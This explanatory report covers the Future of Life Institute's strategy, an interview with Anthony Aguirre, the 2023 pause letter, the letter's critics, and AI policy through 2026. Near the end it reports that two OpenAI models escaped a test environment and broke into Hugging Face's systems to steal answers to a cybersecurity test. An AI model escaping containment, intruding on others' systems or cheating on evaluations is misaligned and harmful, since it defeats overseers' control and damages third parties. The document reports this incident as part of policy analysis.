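# Anthony Aguirre on the Future of Life Institute's strategy and the 2023 pause letter

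## What Aguirre says in the interview

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, helped found it in 2014 and now runs it. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Aguirre says FLI's turn towards open advocacy began with that letter.

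He described the change in a 22-minute interview with Daniel Filan, whose podcast AXRP (the AI X-risk Research Podcast) released it on 9 February 2025. They spoke at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop, a gathering of AI safety researchers run by the non-profit FAR.AI. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports that 160 people attended the event, held in Santa Cruz on 24 and 25 October 2024. Filan had once worked on FLI's grants team, and he appeared with FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark on FLI's own podcast to announce a $25 million grants programme. In the interview he asks Aguirre to explain FLI's positions and hardly ever argues against them, so the conversation is a good record of Aguirre's views but does little to test them.

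Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but Aguirre uses it in his later writing to mean AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and intelligence at or above the top human level. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

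### From research grants to advocacy

Aguirre trained as a theoretical physicist and has worked on the early universe, gravity and the foundations of quantum mechanics. He still holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, according to his Future of Life Institute profile, *Anthony Aguirre*. When he, Tegmark and a few others started FLI, AGI seemed decades away, and he remembers the subject as "pleasantly abstract". Volunteers ran the organisation at first, coordinated by co-founder Victoria Krakovna, according to FLI's *About us*. Aguirre was executive director at the time of the interview. He is now president and CEO, and Tegmark is chair. FLI says it has 35 or more full-time staff in its November 2026 statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*.

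Aguirre says that FLI began as "a more academic group" and that its first large project was funding research. In 2015, he says, it funded the first technical AI safety grants. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Some of the teams worked on law, policy and economics, so the grants were not all technical.

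FLI also held conferences. *Our history* lists one in Puerto Rico in January 2015, one at Asilomar in California two years later, which led to an early set of principles for governing AI, and another in Puerto Rico in 2019. Aguirre says FLI got academics, companies, non-profits and a few policymakers talking when none of them were yet talking to each other. Heads of competing labs sat in one room, "smiling and agreeing with each other". He says that hardly happens now because they have become "bitter rivals" and some of them are close to being enemies. He does not offer this as a reason for FLI's change of method, but it may well be one, since FLI can't bring lab heads together if they won't come.

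Over the following years, FLI narrowed its focus to AI. It continued its work on nuclear weapons and biology, but mostly where they overlap with AI. Aguirre says this is because AI is the danger approaching fastest. He says that if something else turns out to matter more, it will be because a pandemic or a nuclear war came first.

FLI's policy work also grew. Aguirre mentions its part in shaping the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, along with testimony on Capitol Hill and the "Schumer hearings", a series of Senate forums on AI convened by the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer in 2023. He describes much of this work as bringing expertise about AI safety to lawmakers. FLI describes it more combatively in *Our Position on AI* (2024), taking credit for a "successful push" to bring foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, within the scope of the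 Act.

Aguirre says FLI's earlier public positions, against autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, were "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies" than the pause letter. This fits the list of people who signed FLI's 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, which according to *2015 a year in review* included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would have done those companies little harm. In 2017 FLI gathered the support of 3,700 scientists for the UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which did not affect the AI industry. But a pause on training larger models would have stopped the work on which the leading labs were competing.

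Aguirre describes the change as modest, saying FLI has taken "a little bit more of an advocacy role" since the pause letter. FLI's own timeline supports this wording, since FLI had already clashed with industry. In June 2020 it published an open letter urging the European Commission to stand firm against industry lobbying on AI regulation, and Tegmark testified to the European Parliament on general-purpose AI a year before the pause letter.

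### Licences, a pause and provable safety

When Filan asks which policies FLI wants, Aguirre starts with a mandatory licensing system for frontier AI. Developers would have to give stricter safety guarantees as their systems became more powerful, while very light or narrow systems would face almost no requirements.

Filan asks what a company would have to do to get a licence. For the systems of 2024, Aguirre proposes requirements close to what the labs were already doing. They often evaluated a model's capabilities and risks before release, but it was unclear what would happen if they found something dangerous. Aguirre wants a disinterested third party to carry out or check the evaluations, and he wants companies to need its approval before they deploy a model.

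He argues that society treats other hazardous products, such as aircraft, cars and drugs, in much the same way. The maker develops the product, makes a case that it is safe "at some reasonable and quantitatively-defined level", and then sells it. He says the idea feels strange for AI only because the technology sector has had so little regulation.

The comparison fits drugs and airliners better than cars. In the United States, a new drug or airliner needs a regulator's approval before sale, but carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which is closer to the arrangement Aguirre wants to replace. Measurement is a bigger difficulty. Aviation regulators can use failure rates and drug regulators can use clinical trials, but Aguirre does not say what evidence regulators would use for a general-purpose AI model. He also does not say who would issue the licences or which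 models would count as frontier models.

Licensing is the long-term arrangement, but for now, Aguirre says FLI still calls for a pause. He thinks large companies are developing AGI in an unsafe race without oversight, and that they should stop until there is "a much better system in place for managing the risks". This goes further than the 2023 letter, in which FLI asked for a pause of at least six months, because the pause he describes to Filan depends on that condition and has no set length.

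He sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which he says nobody should build without very strong guarantees, "like provable safety guarantees". He says these are not possible at present. Filan brings up computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on "guaranteed safe AI", and Aguirre names others with related programmes, including Tegmark and the researcher Steve Omohundro. He calls these programmes very ambitious and does not promise that they will succeed. He says the problem may have no solution, just as ten kindergartners could not find a way to control a corporate chief executive. He objects to companies going ahead on the assumption that a solution will arrive in time.

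Aguirre refers Filan to FLI's written position, which includes details he leaves out. In it, FLI proposes a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence and a process of "global deliberation and consent" before anyone builds it. FLI also asks for "safety before scaling", meaning that a developer would have to meet safety requirements before training a larger system. The licence that Aguirre outlines for current models comes later, after a company has built a model but before it is deployed.

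By 2026 Aguirre was calling for licensing "both pre-development and pre-release", in a *Statement* (2026) on that September's meetings at the United Nations. He also called for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a ban from national markets for companies that fail basic safety requirements. He demanded a halt to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which does not come up in the interview.

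Aguirre's other main worry is concentration of power. A handful of AI companies could come to dominate the economy, or a government could use AI for surveillance and to suppress dissent. Power could also pass to AI itself, more gradually than if a single system took over, as people hand so many decisions to a network of AI systems that they largely lose control. Aguirre proposes no law against any of this in the interview, and by then FLI had mostly responded by offering research money.

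### The lesson from Metaculus

Aguirre started Metaculus at the same time as FLI. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and build a track record. He meant the two to work together, because anyone who hopes to steer the future needs some idea of what is likely to happen and how a given action would change it. It also helps to know who is good at predicting.

Filan asks how useful the site has been to FLI, and Aguirre replies, "Surprisingly little." He has found that once people have defined a question precisely, almost no decision depends on whether the answer is 70% or 80%, though a hedge fund might care about the difference. He says the useful part is the work that comes before the forecast, which is deciding what one needs to know in order to act and breaking that down into events that will clearly either happen or not. He considers this work valuable almost regardless of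 how the forecasts turn out.

He allows some exceptions. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus gave a higher probability of war than most people did, and Aguirre believes some people left the country because of its forecast. He also points out that the gap between 1% and 10% is large, though people who don't often think in probabilities tend to miss it. AI safety researchers take the site's AGI forecasts seriously because it has a track record, and he says that whether the forecast date is 2030 or 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what they work on. But he can recall very few cases where he thought something was 90% likely and the site put it at 10%.

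His policy proposals do not depend much on forecasts, because the licence requirements rise with what a system can do, whenever it appears. The pause, however, would fail the test he takes from Metaculus. It would end when there is "a much better system in place for managing the risks", and forecasters could not agree on whether that had happened. A government that adopted the pause would have the same trouble deciding when to lift it.

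### What FLI funds, and who funds FLI

FLI still gives away a good deal of money, and one of the two reasons Aguirre gives for its choices is that some work will not happen without philanthropy. FLI funds fellowships for AI safety researchers to build up a small field, and it called for proposals on concentration of power because Aguirre thought many people worried about the subject and few studied it. That call, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million, and FLI eventually chose 13 projects. It gave money to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for articles on how AI developers gain political influence, and to the Canadian research institute Mila for simulations to test defences against AI-driven manipulation of public debate.

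The other reason is speed. Aguirre gives the example of compute security and governance, which means protecting and overseeing the hardware behind powerful AI. He expects this work to happen on its own "but probably much later than we would like", so FLI funds it to make it happen sooner. One FLI project, with the company Mithril Security, explores how to build governance tools into secure hardware. FLI has since created a staff post for a lead for compute security and governance, listed in *Our people*.

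A sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, sets up new groups. It provides seed money, looks for leaders, helps design the organisations and supports their early operations. In October 2024 it had a staff of two. It had fully launched one group, CARMA, a technical AI policy organisation led by Richard Mallah. It had also taken over Wise Ancestors, a project on the extinction of non-human species. The project's aims include preserving those species' genetic data.

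FLI's accounts complicate the idea that it moved from funding research to advocacy. According to the audited figures in *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million (58%) went to charitable organisations as grants and $5.8 million went to media and outreach. An earlier version of *Finances* put 2024 spending at about $17 million, with 49% going to grants and 11% to media and outreach. Both items roughly tripled in a year, and grants remained by far the larger. The accounts do not show how much of the grant money paid for research and how much for campaigning by other groups. The staff list leans further towards advocacy. It has 38 people, counting Aguirre, and 20 of them work in policy.

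Most of FLI's wealth appears to come from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whom FLI calls its "largest donor by far". Musk paid for the early grants. Part of Buterin's 2021 gift serves as an endowment, and FLI says he has no role in its decisions. In 2024 FLI took in only $85,000 from individual and new donors and covered the rest of its spending from the endowment. It accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or AI developers, and it now lists Musk's own AI company among those it refuses. Few advocacy groups can afford to refuse money from both industry and government, and FLI's ability to do so helps explain how it could take a position so opposed to the companies' plans.

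### What the interview leaves out

Aguirre explains how the pause letter changed FLI, but he does not say whether any lab slowed down or any government acted because of it, and Filan does not ask. His remark that FLI "still" calls for a pause implies that none had taken place. FLI was blunter in June 2026, when it wrote in a *Statement* (2026) about Anthropic's warnings on self-improving AI that the 2023 letter "was not heeded."

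*Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's long essay against building AGI, also doesn't come up in the interview. This is partly because he published it on 5 March 2025, more than four months after he spoke to Filan. But he had been writing on the subject for some time. FLI's position paper of May 2024 already cites his essay "Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future", which he doesn't bring up either.

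## What organisers, signatories and critics say about the letter

### The text and the signatures

FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research would continue, as would work on making existing systems safer and more reliable.

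During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit and oversee them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on seven governance measures:

- new regulators that deal specifically with AI
- monitoring of very capable AI systems and of large concentrations of computing power
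- watermarking and provenance systems, which help people recognise synthetic media and trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions that can cope with the economic and political disruption AI will cause

FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. Tegmark said Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had no role in drafting it.

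Published signature totals differ. FLI's counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026, but two researchers who studied the signatories in spring 2023 reported more than 50,000. Early on, pranksters added Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, to the list, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI said that people had shared the letter before its planned release and that it had since improved its checks. The higher total may include names that FLI never verified. FLI's count is safer to use because FLI holds the list.

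### What the organisers wanted

Tegmark explained his aims in September 2023, when the six months ran out. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he told the news site Semafor in Albergotti's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023). He said many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of sounding like Luddites, and he wanted them to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, which AIPressRoom reprinted as *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, he similarly described the goal as moving the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme. He thought this had worked, but he was unhappy that the companies were still going "full steam ahead" and that the United States had no meaningful regulation.

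FLI had described its aim differently in March. It wrote in the FAQ that its "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and work out together how to proceed more safely. It added that the proposal could help build the political will for regulation, so public debate was one of its aims from the start, though not the main one it gave. Tegmark, at least, expected a different effect from the one FLI gave as its main aim.

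Other backers of the letter had said before its deadline that they did not expect it to succeed. This makes Tegmark's similar account more believable, even though he had an obvious reason to give it once the demand had failed. Musk told a conference in France in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to state his view for the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Early signatories told researchers much the same that spring. These statements also give some support to Reid Hoffman, who accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade (Axios, 2023, *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*). Hoffman had a commercial reason to dislike the letter, since he had co-founded Inflection, a company that was building AI models.

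FLI could sincerely ask the labs to pause while expecting them to refuse, because it had asked for a government moratorium as the alternative. By September, Tegmark was relying entirely on governments. He said that the heads of the leading labs were worried too, but that any who paused alone would fall behind and lose their job. He wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to set safety standards, which would cause a pause while companies worked to meet them. In the letter, FLI had instead proposed pausing first, to give people time to write the rules.

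Aguirre told Axios that Britain's upcoming AI safety summit was the best hope for "slowing down" AI development, which Axios called a subtle reframing of the original goal. He also pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can delay AI products if they want to.

In *The Pause Letter*, a retrospective written a year after the letter was published, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had sped up instead of pausing. He welcomed new regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union, but said the technology had advanced faster. He concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". He credited the letter with starting a global debate but did not claim that it produced the new rules. He did not say whether he had expected the companies to agree to pause.

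Both men were judging their own campaign, so their admission that the companies sped up deserves more trust than their claim to have changed the debate. FLI also collected statements from prominent signatories for *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and most were encouraging. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, called the public's response "mindblowing". But the psychologist Gary Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

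### Why early signatories signed

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly all the early signatories at MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories, mostly in late April and early May 2023, and offered questionnaires to those who had no time to talk.

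Many of these signatories neither expected nor advocated a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one to happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Others wanted to slow down in the way FLI proposed. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to give everyone "a chance to breathe a bit". James Koppel, a software researcher, went further and said that nobody could safely build systems more powerful than GPT-4.

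Signatories who didn't expect a pause had other reasons to sign. Some wanted to help developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Reiner said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down but admitted this was impossible to know. Perilli thought nobody with a chance to build AGI first would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

Others were addressing regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, doubted that governments understood the technology well enough to act.

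Nearly all of them hoped to improve the public's understanding of AI. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who studies how models behave in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if it drew attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed". Tegmark said something similar in September.

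Only a few signatories shared FLI's fear of a catastrophe. Most worried more about misinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about how technology companies treated low-paid content moderators in Kenya. The signatories all believed that companies were developing AI too fast, and none of them thought the free market could manage it alone.

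About a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted chose to take part, and those with reservations may have been keener than others to explain themselves. The students also deliberately sought out colleagues at MIT. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and ended it by urging their own field to slow down. Their sample cannot be used to estimate how many of the 31,810 signatories expected a pause. But well-informed people in it signed without expecting or even wanting one, so the signature count is a poor measure of support for a pause.

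### The objections of 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought FLI was asking for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected those who had signed. But he thought FLI had focused on AI that competes with humans, while the real danger would come after AI reached that level. He wanted to shut down all large training runs, and he thought countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent them.

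Yudkowsky had argued for years that the danger was extreme, so he was likely to find six months too short. FLI conceded part of his point in the FAQ, writing that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

Another group of critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong things. The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four responded with a statement on 31 March. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from what people and companies do with it. They wanted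 regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* from DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

They also objected to FLI itself. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they called it a "longtermist organization", meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and connected it with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" colonising space. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, made a similar complaint about priorities in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, saying that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need".

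FLI replied that it cared about both kinds of harm and had supported work on present ones, including the EU AI Act and action by the US Federal Trade Commission. Tegmark told MIT Technology Review that infighting only helped big technology companies "divide and conquer" their critics. Several of FLI's seven measures, including liability and auditing, would apply to present harms, but the pause would not, because it covered only the training of new models.

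Tegmark's defence of the citation was weaker. He said that citing researchers implied only that they endorsed the sentence in question, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. But that sentence is about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", an idea the Stochastic Parrots statement specifically rejected. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whom FLI also cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen existential risks without reaching human level. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, another cited researcher, stood by the letter.

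These critics had their own interest in what regulators focused on, since several of them had built their research around present harms. They were also right to ask who benefited from the letter. PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, and Musk soon founded his own AI company. Tegmark dismissed the idea that Musk was trying to slow competitors. No evidence has emerged that Musk shaped the text, but he had reasons to sign that most other signatories lacked.

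The critics' claim that FLI distracted people from present harms is harder to judge. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had the same concerns as the critics and saw the letter as a way to raise them.

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI answered in its FAQ that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for how powerful a system is, so a pause could apply above some threshold, though it did not set one in the letter.

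It was also unclear what anyone could achieve in six months. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was "not on track to be significantly readier" for powerful AI, which left little hope for protocols that would make it safe beyond a reasonable doubt. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, expected the pause to have very little direct effect. He pointed out that labs could keep collecting data, refining their methods and adding tools to GPT-4. He also doubted existing safety tests. Before GPT-4's release, an outside group had tested a weaker version than the final one, and OpenAI added plug-ins less than two weeks after the release.

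Mowshowitz still supported a pause, because labs that had cooperated once would find it easier to do so again when the danger was greater. He worried more about FLI's condition that labs develop powerful AI only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". He thought this came close to a permanent ban, since hardly any new technology could meet it.

Other critics feared that a pause would help rivals or lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. Chips would keep improving while training stopped, so labs might make one large leap when it resumed. Mowshowitz thought this mattered more for a long pause than for six months. FLI likewise said that six months was not long enough for foreign rivals to catch up.

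This answer is hard to reconcile with FLI's admission that the governance work would take longer than six months. The work would be unfinished if the pause ended on time, and if the pause continued until the work was done, FLI could no longer say the pause was too short for rivals to catch up.

### Did the letter widen the debate?

Mowshowitz refused to sign the letter in 2023 because he thought it deeply flawed, but he was glad that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he wrote that being glad was a mistake. He now thinks the pause letter weakened a better statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also says opponents have used the pause letter for years as "a club" against people who worry about advanced AI, by claiming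 that they all wanted a pause in 2023.

Mowshowitz made this criticism in a post supporting FLI's 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence, and he was admitting an error of his own. He gives no examples of the damage. The pause letter did not scare the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind away from the subject, which counts against part of his argument. All three signed the May statement only two months later.

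Holly Elmore, who organises the campaign group PauseAI US, sees much more progress. In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), she writes that she asked AI safety experts in Berkeley about a pause because the idea had polled well after FLI's letter. They told her that a pause was all but impossible and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. Three years later, she says, a pause is "zooming through the Overton window". She cites the former senator Mitt Romney, who has called extinction risk from AI the most urgent national priority.

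Elmore leads a campaign for a pause, so she has reason to present the idea as gaining ground. She does not say the letter caused the change. Her account and Mowshowitz's could both be right, because a demand can become familiar to the public while making its supporters easier to dismiss in policy debates. AI also became far more capable in those three years, which could have changed many people's minds without the letter.

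## What happened after the letter, and what polls show

Whether the letter widened the debate is hard to settle, but FLI also made concrete requests that can be checked against what governments and companies had done by December 2026.

| Request of March 2023 | Record to December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading lab announced one and no government imposed one | No |
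| Outside audits | Outside groups test many frontier models, mostly with the companies' consent | Partly |
| A regulator for AI | The EU has an AI Office; the United States has no equivalent | In the EU |
| Oversight of large amounts of compute | The EU has a compute threshold; US reporting rules lasted until January 2025 | Partly |
| Liability for harm | The EU extended product liability to software but dropped a separate AI liability law | Partly |
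| Public funding for safety research | Britain funds a state institute; other efforts are smaller | Partly |

In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He did not present this as a response to FLI, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail.

The closest thing to an enforced delay came in the summer of 2026 and affected the release of models rather than their training. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the government acted with few rules and little transparency.

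### Rules and outside testing

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to what FLI wanted on compute. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results, and it required companies to report very large computing clusters. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct.

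Trump brought part of the idea back in an order on 2 June 2026. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the order follows the same logic as the review he had abolished 17 months earlier, which is that the government should see powerful models before the public does. Agencies must design a secret benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked that draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The order relies on tests of what a model can do, whereas FLI had suggested using the amount of training compute.

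On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, writes that the companies promised internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, but took on no legal obligations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

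The EU went further with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and document how their models work. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the Act as passed, the Commission could fine developers from August 2026. But developers do not need approval to train or release a model, so the Act falls well short of the licensing that Aguirre wants.

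The AI safety summit in which Aguirre had placed his hopes took place at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, but they did not agree to slow its development. The British government turned an existing taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models when companies give it access. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

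Outside testing began before the letter, however. Under an earlier name, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-4 before its release. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR has since found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Neither METR nor the British institute can block a release.

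Progress on liability has been weaker. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability law in 2025, though a revised directive on defective products covers software. Member states must apply that directive from 9 December 2026. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. On funding, Britain set aside an initial £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

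### The idea returns in 2026

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that, by May 2026, Claude was producing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. They thought AI might soon be able to design and train its own successors. FLI and Aguirre responded on 8 June and dated the post to "yesterday", but Anthropic had published it on 4 June. Axios published *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) on 4 June, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also gives that date.

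Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. They acknowledged that this would be hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a company that carried on in secret could take the lead. They also wrote that a credible pause needs agreed rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Aguirre had left those questions open when he described his own pause to Filan.

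FLI called the post an "echo" of its 2023 letter and wrote that Anthropic had urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing. This is an exaggeration, since Anthropic asked for the means to pause and set conditions for using them. Aguirre said that companies were recognising "both publicly and privately" that they needed a pause or slowdown in some kinds of development, and he offered to work with anyone who agreed.

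Employees of the frontier companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, and it later reached 1,386 signatures. Just before it was published, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nolan reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

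The employees who signed asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. FLI had asked the labs to stop training larger models immediately, and governments to step in if the labs refused. The employees didn't ask any company to slow down, and they set no date for using the tools.

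Anyone could sign FLI's letter, and many academics and other outsiders did. *Pacing the Frontier* was for people inside the companies that would have to slow down. Its signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

Most of their employees did not sign. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Employees may also have had reasons other than disagreement for not signing, such as not having heard of the statement.

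Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, he said, with support from a third party. His account is second-hand, but it fits the text they signed. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow the race, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. Another OpenAI employee who signed said he was "not in favor of stopping". The CBS News headline "Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development" is therefore misleading.

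Mowshowitz thought this vagueness was a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He doubted that security measures and oversight would help against machines that were rapidly improving themselves.

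### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed and called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of misaligned AI agents could do catastrophic damage.

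He linked to FLI's letter and wrote that pausing "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them could have taught researchers little about how to control dangerous AI. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be very useful with current models.

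This is a good objection to a pause meant for technical research, but it is less persuasive against the rest of FLI's plan. Labs and governments did not need more advanced models to write safety protocols, set up audits and build a regulator, though six months would not have been enough time. Amodei now wants several of the same things.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes this difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

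McKay (2026) was sceptical in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*. McKay points out that the three steps would not slow development much on their own. Amodei said he supported a full international slowdown or even a pause, but thought it unlikely, which McKay found "rather convenient". McKay also suspects AI companies of using talk of catastrophe as marketing. That suspicion is reasonable, but it does not explain the Hugging Face attack, which did happen and embarrassed OpenAI.

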